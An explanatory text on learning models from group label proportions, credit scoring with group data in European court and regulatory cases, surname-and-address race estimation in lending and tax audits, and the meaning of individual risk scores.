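Suppose 3 people in a batch of 10 defaulted. Predicting 1 for the three defaulters and 0 for the others matches the total exactly, but so does predicting 0.3 for all ten, which doesn't distinguish defaulters from the others.

In the example of the two districts from the start, the estimates depend on the model's inputs. If the only input is whether each person rents, proportion matching gives renters a risk of 30% and owners a risk of 5%, because it solves the same equations as Goodman's regression. If district is also an input, the model can fit the totals by giving everyone in district 1 a risk of 10% and everyone in district 2 a risk of 20%, as the neighbourhood model does. A developer who adds postcodes makes this second solution possible.

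In *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023), Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues proved that proportion matching finds the true probabilities if the batches are random, the data is unlimited, and the model is flexible enough to represent those probabilities. When they fitted a model too simple to meet the last condition to 100,000 simulated examples in batches of 500, the training error kept falling while the error on individuals rose.

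*Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that neural networks trained to match group proportions kept making uncertain predictions about individuals throughout training. Large random batches make this worse because their proportions are so similar. If 20% of people are positive, the share in a random batch of 128 typically differs from 20% by only about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that predicts 20% for everyone already fits the totals well.

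### The EasyLLP correction

The 2023 paper also proposed a correction called EasyLLP, which gives each person a substitute label. Take one member of a batch of k people, of whom ka are positive. If the batch is random, the other k − 1 members are a random draw from the population. On average (k − 1)p of them are positive, where p is the overall share. If q is the true probability for someone with this person's details, then on average

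ka = q + (k − 1)p

Subtracting the others' expected positives gives the substitute label

s = ka − (k − 1)p

which equals q on average.

With k = 10, a = 0.3 and p = 0.2, the label is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. All ten people get this label, including the seven who didn't default. In a batch with one default, everyone gets −0.8. Neither number can be a probability, and the labels are meaningful only when averaged over many batches. Their variance is 1.6, ten times the variance of real yes/no labels (0.16).

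In training, the loss for a person with label s is s times the loss for a positive label plus (1 − s) times the loss for a negative one. A label of 1.2 therefore gives the loss for a negative label a weight of −0.2. With the usual logarithmic loss, the model can lower its total loss without limit by pushing the person's predicted probability of being positive closer and closer to 1. Ma and colleagues note in their paper on proportional value classification that negative losses of this kind often cause severe overfitting.

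More data can average out the noise, but it can't remove the bias that arises when the batches are neighbourhoods. The derivation depends on a person's batch-mates being typical of the population, and renters tend to live near other renters. Treat the two districts as batches of 100, with an overall default rate of 15%. Everyone in district 1 gets a label of 10 − 14.85 = −4.85, and everyone in district 2 gets 20 − 14.85 = 5.15. The average label is 2.65 for renters and −1.52 for owners, which would mean default rates of 265% and −152%.

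The cause is the multiplication by k. On average, renters live in districts where the default rate is 4.2 points higher than in owners' districts. If people were grouped into random batches of 100, this difference would be only a hundredth of the true gap between renters and owners, and multiplying by 100 would recover that gap. Here the difference comes from where people live, and EasyLLP turns it into a gap of 417 points.

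### How much data random batches require

The 2025 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues proves how much data is enough when the data comes in random batches of k people, labels are yes/no and the loss is squared error. Let β be the extra error a developer will accept compared with the best model in the class under consideration. Up to constants and logarithms, k/β² people are enough, or k/β if the class includes the true relationship. No method can do better in the second case. The earlier guarantees for EasyLLP required k²/β² people.

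Since k/β² people make up 1/β² batches of k, the number of batches required doesn't grow with batch size. A batch total is roughly as useful for training as one individual label, whether the batch has 10 members or 100.

The method behind this result compares two deviations, the batch's surplus of positives over the expected number and the surplus in the model's predictions:

loss = (1/k) · (k(a − p) − Σ(h(x) − m))² + (m − p)²

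Here m is the model's average prediction for the whole population. In a random batch the members' errors are independent, so on average this formula gives the squared error on individuals. In a simple simulation, the variance of this estimate stayed near 0.034 for most batch sizes and reached 0.055 at 256, while the variance of EasyLLP's estimate grew in proportion to batch size.

They tested the method on particle-physics data, census records and two sets of images, with batches of 1 to 512 examples. The method had the highest accuracy on individual examples at every batch size. On the easier task of telling pictures of animals from pictures of machines, all the methods tested were still above 80% accurate with batches of 64.

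### Matched totals and correct labels

In ordinary training, boosting combines several poor models into a good one. Makhija and Saket (2025) prove in *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* that this can be impossible with batch totals, even in batches of two. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal form three overlapping pairs, and the records show exactly one defaulter in each pair. Any set of labels can match at most two of the three totals, so boosting has no accurate model to find. Correct totals for one fixed set of outcomes could never conflict like this, so the result matters mainly where the totals contain errors.

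They also show that a model that exactly matches even a modest share of the totals for large merged batches must match nearly all the totals for the small batches inside them, provided that each merged batch combines enough small ones. This holds because errors in many small batches rarely cancel out exactly.

"Accuracy" in this paper means the share of batches whose totals the model matches, which can be far from the share of people it labels correctly. In one simulation with random batches of 15, Makhija and Saket trained a simple model on merged batches. It matched 32% of the merged totals and 69% of the original ones, but labelled 97% of individuals correctly. When they built the batches to be difficult, the figures were 17%, 40% and 90%. A model can also match a total while mislabelling individuals, for example by swapping the labels of a defaulter and a non-defaulter.

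### Predicting the whole count

Proportional value classification, the method in the 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues, trains the model on the probability of the exact count. For a batch of two, the probability of one positive is

h₁(1 − h₂) + (1 − h₁)h₂

where h₁ and h₂ are the model's predictions for the two members. If both predictions are 0.5, the probability is 50%. If one is 1 and the other is 0, it is 100%. In the batch of ten with three defaults, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives the observed count a probability of only 27%, while picking out three people with certainty gives it 100%. Training therefore favours models that tell people apart. The count still doesn't show which three defaulted, so the model has to learn that from details that defaulters share across many batches.

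The researchers tested it on image sets with ten classes, where guessing is right about 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on individual images with batches of 128 images, either chosen at random or drawn from clusters of similar images.

| Method | Japanese characters, random | Japanese characters, clustered | CIFAR-10 photographs, random | CIFAR-10 photographs, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
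| Proportion matching | 28% | 72% | 49% | 59% |
| EasyLLP | 49% | 10% | 37% | 16% |
| Proportional value classification | 96% | 96% | 76% | 78% |

Clustering makes EasyLLP no better than guessing on the first data set, as expected from the derivation. It helps proportion matching, probably because the shares then differ more between batches and so carry more information.

*Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed matching the share of pairs, triples and larger sets as well as the average. With 3 defaulters among 10 people, 6.7% of pairs consist of two defaulters, but predicting a 0.3 chance of default for everyone implies 9%. The method had the best average accuracy in all nine combinations of data set and batch type tested. Proportional value classification did much worse on the data sets with 100 classes than on the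 one with ten.

### Comparison with fully labelled training

*Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a developer loses by having only totals, comparing several methods with ordinary training on individual labels. The method it proposes adds a step to proportion matching by giving each member of a batch a provisional label. It chooses the most probable set of labels that matches the totals, then trains on the labels that the model predicts with reasonably high confidence. If 3 of 10 people defaulted, the method provisionally labels the three with the highest scores as defaulters.

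| Data set and method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), proportion matching | 91.6% | 79.8% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with provisional labels | 96.0% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), proportion matching | 71.3% | 53.6% | 25.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with provisional labels | 80.3% | 79.1% | 73.3% | 79.9% |
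| MiniImageNet (100 classes), proportion matching | 64.5% | 27.6% | 9.1% | 74.0% |
| MiniImageNet, with provisional labels | 66.9% | 38.6% | 19.0% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the loss almost disappears. On MiniImageNet, which has fewer training images, accuracy falls from 74% to 19% with batches of 128.

These batches were random, and photographs are an unusually favourable case because almost anyone can tell a cat from a lorry. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes, so assigning each a provisional yes or no could make the model overconfident.

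Even the clustered batches leave out the contextual effects found in real neighbourhoods. A picture of a cat keeps the same label whichever batch it is in, but a contextual effect can make the same kind of borrower riskier in one district than in another. The two newer methods that drop the random-batch condition still assume that, once a person's recorded details are known, their batch gives no further information about their outcome. This assumption is close to coarsening at random, and a contextual effect can violate it.

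The moment-matching paper includes a more realistic test with 13 types of blood cell, mostly grouped by patient. Proportion matching labelled 77% of cells correctly and moment matching 94%. The average accuracy across cell types, which counts rare types as much as common ones, was 33% and 71% respectively. Ma and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on individually labelled test cells. A developer with only group totals could not do this, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

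### Checking the model with individual labels

A developer should get individual labels for at least a random sample of people and keep them out of training. A lender might also have a similar set of older loans with known outcomes, which would allow a fuller test:

1. Train a model on the individual outcomes of the older loans, and measure its accuracy on borrowers held out of training.
2. Hide the outcomes, put the loans into random batches of several sizes, and retrain on the totals. Plot individual accuracy on the same held-out borrowers against batch size.
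3. Repeat with batches formed as they will be in practice, for example by postcode.

Random batches alone are a poor guide to step 3. In the moment-matching paper, proportion matching on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128 was 18% accurate for random batches, 46% for clustered batches and 5% for batches drawn to match preset class shares.

The developer should also compare the model with a baseline that gives everyone their batch's default rate. In the two districts, predicting that nobody defaults is 85% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. A better one is how often the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen non-defaulter, counting ties as half. The baseline scores 60% on this measure, even though it can't distinguish between people in the same district.

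With 1,000 held-out labels, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the developer can get another 1,000 labels, training a model on those alone is worthwhile, because the 2025 guarantee implies that they may be about as useful as 1,000 batch totals.

Testing a model on held-out batches cannot replace testing it on held-out individuals. A model that uses only a postcode's share of renters could predict the totals for new postcodes well and still give everyone in a postcode the same score.

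## Credit decisions made or audited with group data

Some lenders use group data to score an applicant by how other people of the same age, sex or address have repaid. Auditors and regulators use it to check whether a lender treats racial groups differently. The lender often has no record of applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### Svea Ekonomi's refusal in Finland

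The credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man credit for an online purchase. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company used only his age, sex, mother tongue and rural address. Finnish speakers received fewer points than Swedish speakers, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* adds that the company did not assess his own finances.

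Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. It prohibited the company from repeating the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company continued. The data protection ombudsman later ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to explain its automated decision to the man who had complained, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

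The tribunal objected to how Svea Ekonomi used its statistics, not to their accuracy. Rural men may well have defaulted more often than urban women, but that would have been a fact about the group, and the company had no evidence about this applicant.

### The EU Court's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

Most lenders buy scores from a credit agency, which used to make it hard to say whether the lender or the agency had made the credit decision. The lender would blame the agency's score, and the agency would reply that it only supplied a probability. EU data protection law generally prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, but each company could argue that the prohibition applied to the other.

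The EU Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explains that calculating a credit score is itself a prohibited automated decision if the agency's customers rely significantly on the score. The prohibition does not apply if national law makes an exception or the person gives explicit consent.

A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, concerned what the person can find out. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that companies making such decisions must give detailed information about the data and the calculation. The judges considered a formula alone insufficient.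 They suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, an explanation that would have taken one sentence in the Finnish case.

### CRIF's scores in Austria

CRIF, one of Austria's largest credit agencies, gives people scores between 250 and 700. Its customers include banks, phone companies, energy suppliers and the payment company Klarna. The Vienna privacy group noyb says CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of the people in its database and scores them by age, sex and address alone.

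*Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (noyb, 2025) analyzed more than 28,000 scores that CRIF had sent to companies about some 2,400 volunteers. Women's scores averaged 547 and men's 522. Scores were about 2.6 points higher for each additional year of age, so the gap between women and men was about as large as the gap between people ten years apart in age. Scores averaged 523 in Vienna, 519 in Graz and 513 in Linz, compared with 530 in the rest of Austria.

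noyb contradicts itself about which of these matters most. Its article names age as the strongest influence, then quotes its chair, Max Schrems, as saying that the score depends mainly on address and that age and sex have little effect. The city averages can't settle this, because they hide the large differences within each city, which may reflect a strong effect of the street or building.

CRIF told its customers in a letter that its method is scientifically grounded and highly effective at limiting their losses from default. noyb is working with a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with the volunteers' actual finances, but the comparison was unfinished when noyb published *CRIF case shows* (2026) in January. Comparing scores with income would only partly show whether the method works, since a poor person may pay every bill. A better test would be whether people with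 low scores later leave more bills unpaid, and CRIF is in a better position than noyb to run it.

Even if CRIF passed that test, noyb could still be right about individuals, because of the limit on group-based scores described earlier. A phone company with 100,000 customers may lose less money by using such a score, even if the score provides very little information about any one of them.

noyb sued for an injunction against CRIF on 9 June 2026, as reported in MLex's *Credit agency CRIF faces Noyb legal action over Austrian ‘shadow registry’* (2026). CRIF argues that it has a legitimate interest in keeping the database and that its scores do not decide whether a company offers a contract. The second argument matters because of the SCHUFA ruling, which applies only where customers rely significantly on the score.

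Before the first hearing, Austria's Supreme Court decided several separate cases against CRIF. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) presents the decisions as a victory, because the judges held that credit agencies may not collect personal data from address publishers that hold it for marketing. But heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026) reports that the same court allows credit scoring without any real information about how a person pays. The court has therefore outlawed a major source of CRIF's addresses, but not the use of an address to draw conclusions about a person. noyb also plans a damages action and hopes for about €500 per person.

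### Germany's ban on address data

German law now goes further. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act let scorers use addresses as long as they also used other data, but a new section 37a replaced it on 20 November 2026. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) bars scorers from basing automated scores on a person's address, age, sex or name, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Scorers must also be able to show, by a recognized statistical method, that the data they use are relevant to the behaviour being predicted.

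This list includes all of CRIF's inputs for people without a payment record and three of the four that Svea Ekonomi used. But banning these inputs does not remove others that are correlated with them. For example, SCHUFA has used the length of a person's credit history, which is necessarily short for a 22-year-old.

For accuracy, the ban on bank payments works against the ban on addresses, because it excludes salary payments and returned direct debits, which describe the applicant rather than the neighbours. Parliament may have had good privacy reasons for both bans, but an applicant who has never borrowed loses the best individual evidence available to an automated score. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, had criticized the ban on address data for allowing no exceptions.

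The law's reach is somewhat uncertain. Germany's data protection authorities take the view, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), that section 37a directly covers only automated decisions. On that view, a bank can still consult a score that uses addresses if its staff really make the decision. But it needs another legal basis, and if it relies on its own legitimate interests, the authorities expect it to weigh the reasons behind the new exclusions.

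A month earlier, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled on what people can demand to know about their SCHUFA scores. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one man whose estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in answers to the same bank within a year, with no explanation. In a critical commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig explains that the ruling made it easier to prove that a score caused a refusal, because courts will presume it did if the refusal follows soon after the agency sends the score. But a person can demand a detailed explanation only after suffering a concrete disadvantage. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a court in Dresden must now rehear four cases.

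Hubrig argues that people should be able to check a score before they are denied a flat or a loan because of it. The new law seems to meet part of this demand. On request, anyone who produces a score covered by section 37a must disclose the personal data, the weight of the most influential criteria, and how informative that score is. The last item could be the most useful for someone scored mainly by group data, if agencies disclose it honestly.

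### Thin credit files

A credit score can depend heavily on group data even if it uses no address, age or sex. This happens to people with thin files, meaning credit records with few accounts or a short history. The model has little information about them, so it relies on what happened to other people with similar records.

A simple formula shows how. Suppose people who resemble the applicant miss 10% of their payments, and the scorer gives this group rate as much weight as 20 payments of the applicant's own:

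estimated rate = (payments missed + 20 × 0.10) / (payments due + 20)

Someone who has made 180 payments and missed none gets an estimate of 2 / 200, or 1%, and their own record supplies 90% of it. Someone who has made two payments and missed none gets 2 / 22, or 9.1%, and their own record supplies 9% of it. Commercial scores use more complicated models, but any reasonable model has to give a short record less weight, because two payments are weak evidence.

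In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson compared how well credit scores predicted default in different groups. They linked the credit records of about 50 million US consumers to data on income, race and mortgages. The scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for people in the poorest fifth by income than for those with higher incomes.

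They also fitted a separate model to each group, in case the extra noise came from using one model fitted mostly to white and richer borrowers. This made little difference. Most of the extra noise came from the credit records themselves, which contained less information about minority and poorer borrowers. In a simulation of the mortgage market, giving everyone equally precise scores removed about half of the gap in approval rates.

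Lenders can reasonably reply that a noisy score may be the only route to a first loan. If they refused to judge anyone without a long record, nobody could start one. Noise can also help an applicant. With a cut-off at 5%, lenders refuse the person with two payments however reliable they are, but at 12% they lend to everyone with the same short record, including people who will miss a third of their payments.

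Later evidence partly supports the lenders. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Marco Di Maggio and co-authors studied a large US online lender that also used data such as education and employment. It lent to people with low scores and short credit histories whom lenders using a conventional score would have turned away, and many turned out to be good risks. Education is partly group data, since it predicts a person's repayment from how other graduates repaid. A lender that adds group data can therefore improve on a crude score and still misjudge many individuals.

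The reply is weaker when a lender could easily get better information about the applicant. Svea Ekonomi, for example, could have asked the man what he earned. Rent payments or bank records, where the law allows their use, would add information to some thin credit files. A small first loan with a limit that rises after each repayment would also build a credit record, while reducing what the lender can lose by guessing wrong.

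### Estimating race from surname and address

Someone auditing a lender for racial discrimination needs to know the applicants' race. US mortgage lenders must record it, but the rules generally forbid other lenders to ask. Auditors therefore often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the research institute RAND published in 2009. It combines two proxies, surname and address, using census figures for each:

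P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | area) / P(race)

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 100%. Dividing by the national share, P(race), avoids counting it twice. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race.

Here is an invented applicant, with rounded figures:

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
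| People with this surname | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Residents of this census tract | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| National population | 12% | 60% | 28% |
| Surname × tract / national | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Estimated probability | 65% | 33% | 2% |

The applicant is probably Black, even though white people are the largest group both among those with this surname and in this tract. Black people are more than three times as common among those with the surname as in the country as a whole, and two and a half times as common in the tract, so both proxies raise the probability that the applicant is Black.

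The 65% describes everyone with this surname in this tract collectively, and it can be accurate. Problems begin when an auditor uses it to measure a gap.

### How the measured gap goes wrong

Suppose 1,000 people, all either Black or white, apply to a lender. BISG gives half of them an 80% probability of being Black and the other half a 20% probability. The probabilities are calibrated, so 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are Black. The auditor sees only the last column of this table.

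| | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | All denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% probability | 120 of 400 | 25 of 100 | 145 of 500 (29%) |
| 20% probability | 15 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 55 of 500 (11%) |
| Everyone | 135 of 500 (27%) | 65 of 500 (13%) | 200 of 1,000 |

The true gap in denial rates is 14 percentage points. An auditor who assigns each person their most likely race will treat the first half as Black and the second half as white, and will report a gap of 18 points (29% − 11%).

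The alternative is to weight each applicant by probability, so that someone with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. This gives denial rates of 0.8 × 29 + 0.2 × 11 = 25.4% for Black applicants and 14.6% for white applicants, a gap of only 10.8 points. In this example, weighting gives a more accurate result than assigning each applicant a race, but the result is still wrong.

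Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues worked out both errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). Assigning the likeliest race can err in either direction. It mislabels 200 people here, and those 200 are unusual, because a Black applicant with a 20% probability tends to live in a different kind of place from most Black applicants. For weighting, the error has a simple form. With Y for denial, B for being Black and b for the BISG probability,

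weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

The covariance term is positive if Black applicants are denied more often than white applicants who have the same probability. In the example, this gap is 5 points in each half, and the formula gives an error of 3.2 points.

Suppose a loan officer meets two applicants with similar surnames and addresses and turns down the Black one. Auditors want to find this kind of discrimination, but weighting by probability hides part of it. If the lender instead denied everyone in certain neighbourhoods equally often, weighting would measure the resulting gap correctly.

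### Bounds on racial gaps

An auditor may have one data set that links names and addresses to loan decisions and another that links names and addresses to race, but none that links race to decisions. Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou showed in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2022) that the auditor generally cannot determine the exact gap between racial groups from these data, only the range of gaps that fit both data sets. The paper derives the narrowest such range for several measures of fairness.

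For a gap in denial rates, the method amounts to applying the Duncan–Davis bounds separately to people with each set of proxy values. In the first half of the example, 145 applicants were denied. That half includes only 100 white applicants, so at least 45 of those denied must be Black, and all 145 could be. In the second half, the number of Black applicants denied is between 0 and 55. In total, between 45 and 200 of the 500 Black applicants were denied, so the gap is between −22 and +40 percentage points.

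An auditor with that range can't tell which group the lender denied more often. Better proxies narrow the range, and it would shrink to a single number if BISG gave everyone a probability of 0% or 100%. But surnames and addresses rarely produce probabilities near 0% or 100% for Black and white Americans.

### Tax audits by race

A study of US tax audits shows how to narrow the range without better proxies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and address. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), uses data from about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits.

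The researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. They first weighted by probability, which works like the neighbourhood model. They then used Goodman's regression, replacing a district's share of renters with each person's probability of being Black. In the lending example, the regression line rises 18 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so it gives a gap of 30 points as the probability goes from 0 to 100%.

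These estimates become limits on the gap when two associations have known signs. Elzayn and colleagues later developed this approach for area totals as monotone ecological inference. Weighting gives a lower limit if the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The regression gives an upper limit if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability at least as often as those with a lower one. Both conditions hold in the lending example, with denials in place of audits, so the gap must be between 10.8 and 30 points. This range includes the true gap of 14 points and is much narrower than −22 to +40.

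The researchers could check the directions of the two associations in the tax data because North Carolina's voter file records race. They matched the file to tax returns and found that both conditions held. As with the vaccination records, only these directions have to be the same in the rest of the country.

Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not select returns by race. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In simulations, choosing audits to recover the most unpaid tax did not produce a higher audit rate for Black taxpayers, but focusing on wrongly claimed credits tended to. In 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency had also found a disparity in its own initial research.

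The result is informative about the audit system but doesn't show why the IRS audited any particular person. It also depends on calibrated probabilities. Census figures describe residents, who may be quite different from loan applicants. If a lender's applicants in a mostly Black tract are largely white newcomers, BISG will overestimate how many applicants are Black, and both limits can be wrong.

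### Ally Financial and the US rules in 2026

The best-known use of BISG against a lender came in December 2013. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department accused Ally Financial, a large car-loan company, of letting dealers mark up interest rates at their discretion in a way that cost minority borrowers more. Using BISG, the agencies estimated that Black borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points more in markup than white borrowers, and Hispanic and Asian borrowers a little over 0.2 points more. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties.

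Ally had not recorded anyone's race, so the estimates relied on BISG. A study commissioned by a lenders' trade group argued that the method misidentified many borrowers and overstated the differences. This criticism had some force, because the CFPB usually put the probabilities directly into a regression, the method that gives 30 points instead of 14 in the example above. The regression would have overstated the gap at Ally if borrowers of the same race paid higher markups when their names and addresses made them look more likely to be Black, but nobody measured whether they did.

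The government also had to decide whom to pay under the settlement. It sent cheques automatically to borrowers with a very high probability of belonging to a minority, and asked others to confirm that they qualified. Asking was the sounder approach, because it takes little effort and an estimate good enough to show a gap across 235,000 borrowers can still be wrong about an individual borrower.

In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on this kind of car lending. A much larger change to the legal basis for such cases came on April 22, 2026, when the CFPB published a final rule removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. Under that doctrine, a lender can break the law through a neutral-looking policy that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended. According to Husch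 Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never before taken the position that the act doesn't authorize disparate impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

NCLC, a consumer-law centre, points out that the deleted wording dated from 1977 and that the change follows a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement across the government. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but the CFPB argues that the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race doesn't refer to a policy's effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree.

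The new rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act, the mortgage-reporting law and state disparate-impact laws unchanged (KPMG, 2026). Mortgage lenders are therefore still subject to federal housing law, but they already record applicants' race and have little need for BISG. Auditors need BISG most for car loans and credit cards, where a gap in outcomes now matters mainly under state law or as a reason to look for evidence of intentional discrimination in individual files.

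## What a risk score says about one person

A lender with an applicant's complete file does not need proxies such as surname and address, but the risk score is still based on data about other people. A "30% risk" means that about 30% of past borrowers with similar records defaulted. Those borrowers are the applicant's reference class.

People often misunderstand such figures. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. The standard meaning is that it rains the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when the weather is like today's.

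### The reference class problem

Past borrowers can resemble an applicant in many ways, and each way can give a different risk. Suppose the applicant is 26, self-employed and rents, and the lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers:

| Reference class | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Renters | 4,000 | 480 | 12% |
| Renters under 30 | 900 | 162 | 18% |
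| Self-employed renters | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| Self-employed renters under 30 | 12 | 3 | 25% |

Every rate is correct, and the applicant belongs to all five classes. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because it has only 12 people and its 25% rate has a margin of error from 9% to 53%. Adding a few more details would leave only the applicant in the class. A statistical model avoids the problem of small classes by also using information from people who are only partly similar, but the developer still has to choose which facts to include.

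The reference class can even be drawn from the person's own record. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who failed statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

People can easily mistake a risk figure for a large group for one person's own risk. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to the top of a range on a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for women with a mutation in either of two genes.

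Dawid divides theories of probability into "groupist" and "individualist" theories. On a groupist view, a probability is a frequency in a collection of people or events. The 12% then describes the 4,000 renters, and the applicant has no probability of default except as a member of some group. On an individualist view, a single event can have a probability. In one version, that probability is a particular forecaster's personal judgment, expressed as the odds at which they would bet on this applicant defaulting.

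The two views often lead to the same number. A forecaster who knows nothing that sets the applicant apart from the other renters should bet at 12%. Once the forecaster learns something relevant, such as the applicant's age, the right bet changes, even though the renters' default rate is still 12%.

There is also a limit to how much careful forecasters can disagree. Suppose two weather forecasters have the same information, and each one's average forecast matches how often it rains, both overall and on any set of days they could pick out in advance, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Dawid explains that their forecasts for single days must then converge over time. But the forecasts they converge on depend on the information they have. On days when both say 40%, a third forecaster with wind and temperature data might say 10% on some and 80% on others, averaging 40%.

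Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information used, and writes that "there are no such things" as "objective" individual risks. Philosophers who believe that single events have real propensities would disagree, but they offer no way to measure them. Either way, a lender should report the facts a score is based on along with the score.

### The dispute over violence-risk tools

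Courts and psychiatrists use risk scores to help decide whom to detain, and in 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such scores are nearly useless for individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts offenders into nine categories. Its developers had followed 618 offenders, of whom 192 committed another violent act. Here are four of the categories, with the 95% intervals that Hart and his co-authors calculated:

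| Category | Offenders | Violent again | Rate | Interval for the group | Interval for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The last column is so wide that they called the results for individuals "virtually meaningless". Both sets of intervals come from Wilson's formula for a proportion:

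(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the group in category 5, p is 0.35 and n is 116. To get an interval for one person, Hart and his co-authors kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain why it is a mistake to put a group's reoffending rate, such as 35%, into a confidence interval formula with n set to 1. One person either reoffends or doesn't, so the observed rate in a sample of one must be 0% or 100%. The formula's 95% interval is 0–79% in the first case and 21–100% in the second. If the person's true risk is 20%, only the first interval contains it, and that interval occurs 80% of the time, not 95%. Changing n also doesn't change what the formula estimates, which is the rate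 in the group that supplied the data.

Hart and his co-authors' own example shows the error clearly. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. For a single deal, their method gives an interval of 12–99%. But a player who knows what is in the deck knows that the chance is exactly 75% and is uncertain only about the outcome.

Karl Hanson and Philip Howard also objected in 2010 that an interval meant to cover the possible outcomes for one person has to run from "no" to "yes" for any risk between 5% and 95%. They imagined a test that divides offenders into a group with a 94% chance of reoffending and a group with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the prison system, yet members of both groups would get the same interval.

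Later attempts to defend the argument also failed. Cooke and Michie applied a formula for continuous outcomes, such as weight, to a yes/no outcome. Hart and Cooke then calculated intervals from data on 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had reoffended. Those intervals were wide, but they described groups of people with the same score, so a larger sample would narrow them.

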